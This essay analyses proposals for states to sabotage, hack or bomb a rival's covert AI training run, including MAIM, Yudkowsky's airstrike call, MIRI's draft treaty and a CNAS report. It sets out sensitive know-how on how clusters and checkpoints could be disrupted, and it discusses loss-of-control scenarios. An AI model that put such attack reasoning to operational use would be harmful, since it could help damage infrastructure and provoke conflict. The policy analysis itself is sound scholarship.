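# Sabotage and Military Strikes to Stop a Covert AI Training Run

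## What stopping a training run by force involves

A state that learns of a rival's secret effort to train a very powerful AI system could sabotage or hack the computers doing the training, or bomb the building that holds them. The best-known version of this idea appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that the threat of such attacks can deter any one state from pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Some analysts would rather use force to uphold an international ban, and others think that attacks would fail or start a war. Much of the disagreement is about what a training run physically is and what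 remains of it after an attack.

### The run and its machines

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight. The weights start more or less at random. The developer then feeds the network examples, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the network is useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This long, continuous computation is the training run. A lighter stage, called post-training, then refines the result.

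A model improves gradually during training, so the weights on day 80 of a 90-day run already make up a working model, though probably a weaker one than the run would produce by day 90. An attacker who strikes late in the run faces a rival that already has much of what it wanted.

No single chip could do this work in a useful time, so developers divide it among many chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how, about once a second, every chip computes its share and then all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. A step cannot end until the slowest chip has finished, so overheating chips or a congested network link can cut the speed of the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from seconds to hours.

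A training run takes place on a cluster, which consists of chips, a network, a power supply and cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts (MW) by themselves, and about 150 MW with servers and network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for the same number of chips, so the order of magnitude seems right. The network is also bulky, with 292 switches in a reference design for only 8,192 chips. Copper cables between racks work up to about 3 metres and the usual optical ones up to about 50, so designers have to pack the equipment tightly.

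According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and training clusters are costly and slow to rebuild.

Yet they also break down constantly without anyone attacking them. Teague and colleagues cite the most detailed public case, Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If the failure rate per chip stayed the same, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. (That is a crude extrapolation, since operators of bigger clusters presumably work harder at reliability.)

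Developers cope with hardware failures by saving checkpoints, which hold everything a run needs to resume. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), an account of training on the Aurora supercomputer, lists the contents of a checkpoint as the weights, the current step number, and the optimizer state, which is the training algorithm's running record of past adjustments. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of large runs, describes how the system isolates faulty hardware and restarts from the latest checkpoint. Operators of big clusters are therefore well practised in recovering from sudden stops, and an attack that only interrupts the computation does no more than an ordinary fault such as a bad cable. To achieve more, the attack has to deprive the developer of something it cannot quickly replace. Whether checkpoints belong in that category is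 one of the main points in dispute.

### What makes a run covert, and why a rival might fear it

A run is covert when its operator hides it from other states, whether or not any agreement forbids it. The operator may hide the building itself. Teague and colleagues call such undeclared facilities "dark compute", and ways to find them include spies, whistleblowers and the study of power grids. The operator may instead hide only the work done inside a known building. Kimpson and colleagues study the case where the operator of a monitored data center declares that its chips are answering users' requests but uses them to train a model.

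The hard part of attacking a hidden site is finding it. If the site is known, the attacker knows the location but lacks proof of what the machines are doing, and an attack might also knock out ordinary services that share the hardware.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state would care so much about another state's software project. The first is dominance. They imagine AI systems that locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or that make a leak-proof missile defence possible, so that one state no longer has to fear retaliation. They think such a lead could open up quickly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. They illustrate this with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the whole effort went only ten times faster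 than today's, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. On this view, completing one particular run could matter enormously, because the finished model might be the first able to start the process.

Whether superintelligence would make a successful first strike possible is far from settled. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, while other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. They add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

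The second reason is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, systems at that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. A state could fear this even from a rival whose intentions it trusts completely, because the danger would come from the system itself and would not be confined to the rival's territory.

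Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to preventive war (war against a threat they expect later) when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They see several reasons why this might not happen over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and the most likely rivals, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think leaders might accept the risk of nuclear war if a rival's AI was evidently going through runaway improvement.

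The goal of an attack depends on which of the two fears motivates it. A state that worries about falling behind may be content with a delay long enough to catch up. For a state that worries about loss of control, a delay helps only if people use it well, such as by learning to control the systems or agreeing not to build them. That state's own AI project also adds to the risk it worries about.

### Ending, delaying and degrading

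People who discuss these attacks tend to speak of "stopping" or "disabling" a run, but these words can refer to at least three different results. Hendrycks and colleagues write of disabling a project, of interference that leaves the trained model "lackluster", and of a standoff that postpones superintelligence.

*Ending* the project means that the rival gives up or can no longer continue, which is much harder to achieve than ending a run. A developer whose cluster has been destroyed still has its staff, code and data, may well have its checkpoints, and can look for chips elsewhere. It may also have other ways to build a better model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came mostly from larger initial training, but recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. To end a project, an attacker therefore has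 to destroy nearly all of these assets or change the minds of the people in charge.

*Delaying* a training run means that the same model, or one about as good, arrives later. How much later depends on how long the developer needs to find working hardware and how much computation it has to repeat.

*Degrading* the model means that the run finishes, perhaps on schedule, but produces a worse model than it should have. This appeals to an attacker because the victim may never learn why. But a developer that tests its model and finds it disappointing can go back to an earlier checkpoint, if it has a clean one, and then the attack has only caused a delay. For anyone who fears loss of control, it is also unclear whether degrading the model helps, because hidden damage might make it weaker or might just make it less predictable.

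The means of attack also come in three kinds. In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers interfere with the run so that it fails or produces a poor model, while the operator blames ordinary faults. In an open cyberattack, hackers disable the data center or the power plant that supplies it, in a way the victim cannot overlook. In a physical strike, missiles, drones or bombs damage the site or its power supply, as Iranian drones did to three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues call all three "maiming attacks" and place them in this order on an escalation ladder, with espionage below them and broader hostilities above. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

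The choice of sabotage, cyberattack or bombing does not by itself determine whether a training run is degraded, delayed or ended. Sabotage that causes months of unexplained faults could delay a run. A missile that destroys the cluster but leaves a good checkpoint in another city also causes a delay, with far worse political consequences.

### An example run

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, a state begins a covert training run that will take 90 days on 100,000 chips at one site. A rival detects the run on day 45, then takes 35 days to confirm the finding, decide to attack and prepare. It attacks on day 80, with 10 days of work left.

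This is a modest cluster by current standards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI infrastructure, lists a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s as the world's largest in September 2024, and finds that the record has since doubled about every seven months. As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle, which serves the developer Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW of computing power and Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The example run, at 150 MW, would take up about a seventh of New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its data center estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The figures are also for capacity, and a large site may be running many separate jobs, so a rival can learn little from its size alone about whether one enormous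 run is under way.

Suppose the attack on day 80 destroys every chip. The table shows when the model would be finished under various assumptions, if halving the number of chips doubles the computing time.

| Latest surviving checkpoint | Replacement hardware | Run finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 80 | 100,000 chips, at once | Day 90 | None |
| Day 80 | 50,000 chips, after 30 days | Day 130 | 40 days |
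| None | 100,000 chips, after 30 days | Day 200 | 110 days |
| None | 50,000 chips, after 30 days | Day 290 | 200 days |

The physical attack is the same in every row. The 30 days are an assumption that only makes sense if the developer can take over existing chips from other work. New construction is much slower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the largest sites, which are built unusually fast, take somewhat under two years to go from empty land to operation.

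The effect of the attack's date depends on whether the checkpoints survive. If they are destroyed, a late attack delays the developer more, because more work is lost. If they survive and the replacement cluster is smaller, an early attack causes the longer delay, because more of the run remains to be done on the slower machines. The attacker would have to choose a date without the information assumed in the table. It would probably not know how many days of the run were left, let alone where the copies of the checkpoints were.

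Most of the disagreements can be put as questions about this case, several of them about engineering. Is it realistic for the rival to detect the run on day 45, or would it notice only on day 85 or after the model was finished? Could hackers keep the cluster down for longer than its operators need to restart it? Do the developers store checkpoints off-site, and could an attacker reach them there? The answers would change if the 100,000 chips were under a mountain or spread over five sites.

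The prospect of an attack on day 80 might deter leaders from starting a covert run, or it might only lead them to hide the run better. If the attack came anyway, they would have to decide whether to retaliate, and against what. It is also doubtful whether international law would let a state use force against a computation that has not yet harmed anyone, and whether a data center that also serves civilians would be a lawful target in a war already under way.

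## The case for sabotage as a deterrent

The leaders in the example run have to guess, before day 1, whether a rival will find their cluster and disable it. If they expect sabotage, they may decide that the run is not worth starting. MAIM depends on this expectation, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states will form on their own, without lengthy treaty negotiations, once they understand their situation.

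### From fear to restraint

The argument starts from the two fears of dominance and loss of control. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, combines them by arguing that a developer's rivals are in danger whether or not it keeps control of its AI. So a rival doesn't need to answer the hard technical question of whether anyone can control such a system first.

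If a state built superintelligence, its neighbours would have to rely on it to keep control of the system and leave them in peace. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. They worry less about any particular "superweapon" than about how fast the leading state could keep inventing new ones.

Superintelligence may not confer a decisive advantage. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments might be extremely concerned anyway, even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. This helps the case for MAIM, which depends more on governments fearing a decisive advantage than on superintelligence actually providing one.

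The next step in the argument is that frightened states will act. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the original paper, describes a scenario in which Beijing is close to building an AI system that can keep improving itself. The United States might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, whether or not Beijing could control the system. If the United States were ahead, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would have the same reason to threaten American data centers.

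Several critics doubt that governments will have the foresight for this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units already routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. That seems right about spying and planning, but it is weaker evidence that a government would decide to attack, because a cyber unit can plan an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data center without any president approving it.

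The attack also has to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground, lax security at most AI developers, and supply chains for the best AI hardware that powerful states could block for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on competing. Most of these points show that an attacker could reach a project, but not that it could do lasting damage, which depends on factors such as whether the checkpoints survive.

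If all this holds, leaders should hold back from starting a covert run. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make an opponent suffer for an act, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the act fail. Nuclear deterrence is mostly punishment, while MAIM is mostly denial. Suppose the leaders in the example put the chance of losing their run at 90 percent. They would then pay the full price of a cluster for a one-in-ten chance of finishing, and they would reveal their intentions. How bad that looks to them depends on how much they want the resulting AI and what they would lose by trying and failing.

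### The escalation ladder

The bottom rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival's project is and where it is located. Spying does no harm to the training run, but every later rung depends on what it finds. Hendrycks thinks American companies are easy to spy on. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he called the United States "basically an open book" and suggested that one undiscovered flaw in Slack, a workplace chat program, would expose several leading developers at once.

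The next option is covert sabotage, in which recruited or blackmailed insiders tamper with the weights, the training data or the factories that make the chips, or hackers quietly degrade the training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators looked for ordinary faults. They think training runs are a promising target for this kind of sabotage because even an undisturbed run is hard to predict, and a disappointing model does not prove that anyone interfered.

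The third rung is open cyberattack. The attacker can no longer pass the damage off as an accident, but can hope for a faster and more definite result. An open attack also sends a message, which undetected sabotage cannot do.

Physical strikes are the fourth rung. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some leaders may consider them if everything else has failed, on the grounds that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse, but they doubt that strikes will be necessary. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called a strike "extremely escalatory" and said that an attacker could disable the surrounding power plant instead. He wanted states to develop cyberattacks for this purpose.

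The most severe step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI or moves onto the escalation ladders that already exist between nuclear powers. This changes the kind of deterrence as well as the level of violence, because the state is now threatening to punish its rival rather than to stop the rival's computers.

The rungs are ordered by openness and violence, not necessarily by effectiveness. If hackers can keep a cluster down for months, a state can stay on the lower rungs and the arrangement is fairly mild. If they can only cause the kind of stoppages that operators already handle every few hours, the state has to choose between accepting the rival's model and bombing the site. Much of MAIM's appeal depends on the claim that strikes are unnecessary, and that claim depends on what cyberattacks can do.

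### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement would need active maintenance, and they propose several measures to keep it from escalating into war. Most of these measures have a precedent from the Cold War.

Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know the escalation ladder. The owners of a disabled data center are less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a general war if they know that their rival treats cyberattacks as a limited response to one kind of AI project. The rival's willingness to attack also has to be common knowledge, since a threat cannot deter a state that doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that they have an option short of missiles.

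A second proposal is to build large data centers in remote places. Nuclear planners had a similar principle, called city avoidance, of aiming at military bases rather than cities. Location matters even without a missile strike, because an attack on a power plant that also supplies a city would cut off the city's power too. A remote site with its own power supply would avoid this. It would also make an attack easier to order, which would make the threat more believable but give a nervous government one less reason to wait for better evidence.

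The most unusual measure is an agreement between states not to protect their largest AI projects too well. It is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a giant data center would be slow and very expensive, but they fear that even a rumour of it could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to computer security in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. He argued that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make a company less competitive by driving away many of its staff, and leave the world less stable.

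This is in tension with another part of the same strategy. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, developers must guard model weights like classified intelligence to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The two demands are compatible only if the defences stop a terrorist group but not a major intelligence agency. That leaves a narrow range of acceptable security, and a company whose weights have been stolen by a foreign state will probably not accept that the gap in its defences helps stability.

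Inspections would address a different danger, that a state might attack a data center that only serves ordinary customers. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand similar openness about AI. No state wants foreign inspectors reading its code, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might read it instead and report only whether the site complies. They admit that this is speculative.

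Joint off-switches would go further by letting states shut down a suspect cluster through a mechanism agreed on beforehand. They could halt a run without damaging anything and resume it if the suspicion proved wrong. But every owner would have to trust the others not to press the switch in an unrelated dispute, and a covert cluster would presumably have no switch.

### Why recursion is the red line

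A deterrent needs a specific target. Threatening every AI project would be absurd, given how much states want from the technology, so the proposed threat applies to the activity that a rival could not tolerate, which is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists people.

One reason for the choice is that recursion might produce a sudden lead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months might be enough if the leader could use it to start research at machine speed. The other reason is that recursion would proceed with very little human supervision, which would increase the risk of losing control. Recursion therefore raises both of the fears with which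 the argument began, and even a state's allies would have reason to object to it.

Other dangerous abilities work less well as triggers for sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology would give the great powers a reason to cooperate, and probably not a reason to sabotage each other, because biological weapons appeal mainly to weaker actors. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as a trigger because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. A huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves is at least a definite activity, though other states may find it hard to detect.

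David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has objected that recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections are of months to years. If Abecassis is right, they would use the inspections to support an earlier red line with a wider margin.

MAIM's proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, and training a model is not in itself a recursion. If human researchers designed the model in the example run and are supervising its training, the developer has not crossed that line on day 80, however alarming the model may be. The developer crosses it later, when it sets many copies of the finished model to work on a successor. A rival that bombs the cluster on day 80 is acting earlier than the red line calls for, presumably because it doubts that it will get another chance.

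### The restatement of September 2025

Most early critics compared MAIM unfavorably with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff its name alludes to. MAD depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. AI projects have no equivalent. A state also knows where a nuclear missile came from, but it may never find out who corrupted its training run.

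Hendrycks and Khoja think these objections apply the wrong test. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, in which a state disables a rival's project because the project itself is an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack. MAIM therefore does not require forces that can survive a first strike. It also does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a leader who expects a project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is.

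This is a good answer for denial, where MAIM only has to break things and can do without attribution. It fits less well with the rest of the essay, which recommends that states escalate step by step to show their growing discomfort, and treats early attacks as a message that a rival has crossed a line. MAIM probably does need attribution to send that message. If the operators blame a bug, they learn nothing about anyone's red line, and if they suspect the wrong country, the result could be worse than sending no message.

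Writers on war usually reserve "pre-emption" for an attack on an enemy that is about to strike, as opposed to a preventive attack. The original paper speaks of "preventive sabotage", which seems the better description of most cases, because an unfinished model cannot be used to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja can call it pre-emption because they regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to survival, and they even argue that a bid for such dominance can count as an act of war. They compare such pre-emption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China has nuclear weapons it could retaliate with, and Iran had none.

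Hendrycks and Khoja's reply on escalation has perhaps most influenced how supporters present the idea. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had warned that states might attack too early, acting on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but blame the race to superintelligence for it. They argue that states in such a race would have reasons to sabotage each other even if nobody had ever written about MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war to being left behind. In their view, MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections would reduce a danger that already exists.

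The first half of this argument is persuasive. The incentive to interfere comes from what a rival might gain, and it exists whether or not analysts discuss it. The second half is harder to establish. A known escalation ladder may prevent misunderstandings, but a government that has declared sabotage a normal response, and has built the tools for it, may also use it sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a hidden and heavily fortified race, and it does look better than that. It is much less obvious that MAIM is better than an agreement to stop or a policy of leaving rivals' projects alone.

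Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful if it pushed a determined rival toward slower and safer methods, or forced it to spend on defences what it would otherwise spend on research. This is reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM prevents bids for dominance. They continue to make that stronger claim as well.

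### Description or recommendation?

It is not always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a plan. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default result of states' incentives and deny that they are advocating attacks. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later and did not claim that China was already thinking in these terms.

Others have mostly read it as a plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists it among governance proposals that borrow from nuclear strategy. In an announcement, the Center for AI Safety presented deterrence as one of the paper's "recommendations" and urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend deterrence, calling it "our best option" in their title.

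The threat of sabotage is probably best read as a forecast, and the ladder, the remote sites, the inspections and the improved cyber weapons as recommendations. These need different evidence, because someone can accept that states will be tempted to sabotage each other and still think it unwise to prepare for it openly. The forecast itself could also be wrong. A reader of the newsletter, passing on a point from the writer Robert Wright, asked why rivals were not already sabotaging American projects if sabotage was rational. Governments may not yet have taken superintelligence seriously, which is roughly what Hendrycks believed in March 2025, or they may have expected to steal the results. Outsiders would also struggle to tell successful covert sabotage from no sabotage at all, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence against the forecast.

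The 2025 texts remain the main statement of the view, and Rendall and colleagues still cited the original paper for it in 2026. In that paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff as a stage, after which they hope states will carry out a slow intelligence recursion together, under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly want deterrence to hold for "some years", until states can check on each other well enough to rely on verification. By then, the threat of sabotage would be backing up an agreement.

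## The case for force to enforce a ban or prevent a rival's breakthrough

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten each other's projects first and reach an agreement later. Some AI safety researchers would start with the agreement and use force only against anyone who defies it. The case for force can also be purely national, with one country acting alone to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

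### Airstrikes against a rogue data center

The best-known call to back a ban with force is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster and training run and to cap the computing power anyone may use for training. The cap would fall over the years as algorithms improved and needed less computation for the same result. Militaries would not be exempt. States would track every AI chip sold and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster.

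He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to declare that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that this asks readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war the policy might cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and that a nuclear war would kill half of them. A strike that removed the danger completely would, on average, save more people than it killed as long as its chance of causing nuclear war stayed below 20 percent. If it only delayed the run and removed a tenth of the danger, the limit would drop to 2 percent. Yudkowsky thinks the chance of extinction is much higher than 10 percent, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a higher risk of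 war. But the argument depends just as much on what the strike achieves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the proposal assumes, among other things, that outsiders can spot and interrupt some level of AI progress and that the interruption prevents smarter-than-human AI.

A commenter under a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed anything. Yudkowsky's premise is that humanity lives or dies together, so a non-signatory's cluster endangers the signatories too. This explains why the signatories would want to attack the cluster, but not why the non-signatory should accept that they have the right to.

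### Moving the red line back

MIRI argues that MAIM's red line, fully autonomous AI research, is about as late as a red line could be. A developer could switch the same AI systems from ordinary programming to AI research, leaving a rival very little time to notice and respond. It could also approach the line in steps so small that none seemed to justify a war. Foreign spies would also have to judge a model's abilities, when even its developers can't reliably predict them or how much post-training will add. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

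MIRI would therefore draw the line at the production of advanced chips, or at their concentration in data centers. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky's trigger for an airstrike was already the building of a cluster, before any training had begun. Building a large site takes much longer than the 90-day example run, so other states would have more time to notice.

An early attack might also achieve more, because a building site holds no partly trained model for the developer to rescue. MIRI probably needs this advantage to justify relying on airstrikes to enforce a ban, because *Refining MAIM* is otherwise sceptical of attacks. It reports that not even missile strikes had halted AI development in the tabletop exercises its author had joined or followed, in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects.

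An early line would cover a lot of harmless activity. MIRI concedes that it would delay some benefits of AI. States would also have to threaten factories or half-finished buildings that might never have contributed to training a dangerous AI.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

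The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for a large run, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit. The 100,000 chips in the example run would pass it in about seven hours and finish at roughly 300 times the limit. An inspector who found that cluster would not need to assess the model's capabilities to identify a violation.

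This margin would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years at that pace, about 400 chips could do the work of the original 100,000. Spies would struggle to find such a small cluster, and an air force couldn't bomb it without knowing where it was. The draft therefore restricts research as well, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to detect violations. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but regard it as unavoidable here.

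Force is the last step in enforcement. The coalition first offers reluctant countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, while export controls keep chips and chipmaking equipment from those that don't join. Diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions come next. If a country still works towards superintelligence, members may use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The notes to Article XII describe these "Protective Actions" more explicitly, with airstrikes as a last resort and a review to guard against abuse.

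An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, governs the agreement, but the main text lets member countries escalate without waiting for a Council vote. This allows a fast response, but a country could also attack based on its own reading of the evidence.

The arrangement looks most workable against a smaller state that both great powers want to stop. If the violator is the United States or China, no higher authority can enforce the agreement. The other power would have to threaten its rival much as it would under MAIM, though inspections and agreed limits would help it judge what its rival is doing. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders who suspect a covert project may be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

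Scher and colleagues also accept a risk by leaving existing chips in use. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories, a defiant state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services they already have. With the chips still in place, a government that expelled the inspectors from a 100,000-chip site could begin the example run that week. Other states would then have at most 90 days to respond, the kind of rush that an early red line should prevent. Scher and colleagues rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules, and they say that the will to adopt such an agreement does not yet exist.

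### Preventing a Chinese breakthrough

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration who now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The report soon led to headlines about bombing Chinese data centers, but its formal recommendation is milder. It calls for the US government to run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes uses AGI to mean AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks.

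At an event a week later, he said that to prepare, agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence would justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. They would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, taking into account that a strike could lead to general war.

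All this applies only if China has achieved AGI, or is about to, while the United States has not. American developers are currently months ahead, so Stokes is considering a surprise Chinese breakthrough. He does not predict one, but assumes that AGI is imminent or exists and asks what policymakers would then face.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, he reasons that states already half accept them as normal behaviour short of war. Missiles and bombs are his final option, and he would consider using them even before China had AGI. He calls this the most dangerous choice, with the most risk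 of escalation, and concedes that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

Other parts of the CNAS report weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to find valuable and affordable uses for it and might sometimes fail. If so, the United States might have time to catch up or to steal the technology, and he recommends preparing for such theft. He adds that AGI might not arrive at a single observable moment, which could leave no obvious time to attack. He is also unsure whether China is set on building AGI. An honest exercise could well conclude that no plausible evidence would justify bombing. That would be a useful result, and it is a good reason to separate the request for an exercise from support for a strike.

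### The reaction in China and elsewhere

Most critics treated the report as a proposal to strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centers over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) repeated the charge of recklessness in its headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It complained that the report treated a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure.

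*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its language is harsh, but its worry about how close CNAS is to government is reasonable. Kurt Campbell, a CNAS co-founder, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the commentary suggested that Stokes's ideas could enter official policy by a similar route. It also warned that no country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids would be secure once others could label them a strategic threat. It called for international cooperation on AI but did not suggest that China should slow down.

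TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asked whether China could claim the same right to bomb American data centers. If the justification is that a rival's AGI would be intolerable, it is hard to see why China could not. China would have the better claim at present, since American developers are closer to AGI. Stokes could answer that he is advising one government on its interests, not proposing a rule for all governments. But his advice would still give China a reason to prepare similar strikes.

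### Decision, evidence and escape

Under Stokes's approach, the US government would judge the evidence, choose the response and carry it out. MIRI's coalition would add other governments and a review, although a determined member might still act alone. The larger difference is that the coalition's members would accept the limits themselves before using force against anyone else. As a member, the United States would give up pursuing superintelligence, whereas Stokes's scenario leaves it free to continue.

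The evidence would differ too. MIRI's draft relies mainly on physical facts, such as how many chips a country has and whether inspectors can reach them. These are hard to establish about a hidden site, but two governments looking at the same building could agree on what they had found. Whether a system counts as AGI is a judgement about its ability, and Stokes would have the United States consider acting on a forecast that a rival will reach it. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection that AGI is too vague for a red line also applies here.

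A government that wanted to avoid attack under the MIRI agreement could declare its chips, admit inspectors and keep its training runs below the limits. China has no comparable way to avoid attack in Stokes's scenario. It could stop short of AGI while its rival continued, but it would have trouble proving that it had stopped. Stokes recommends diplomatic channels with AGI on the agenda, and in May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set one up for AI. Until such talks produce a form of verification, a Chinese developer that disclosed its largest cluster would mostly be helping American planners target it.

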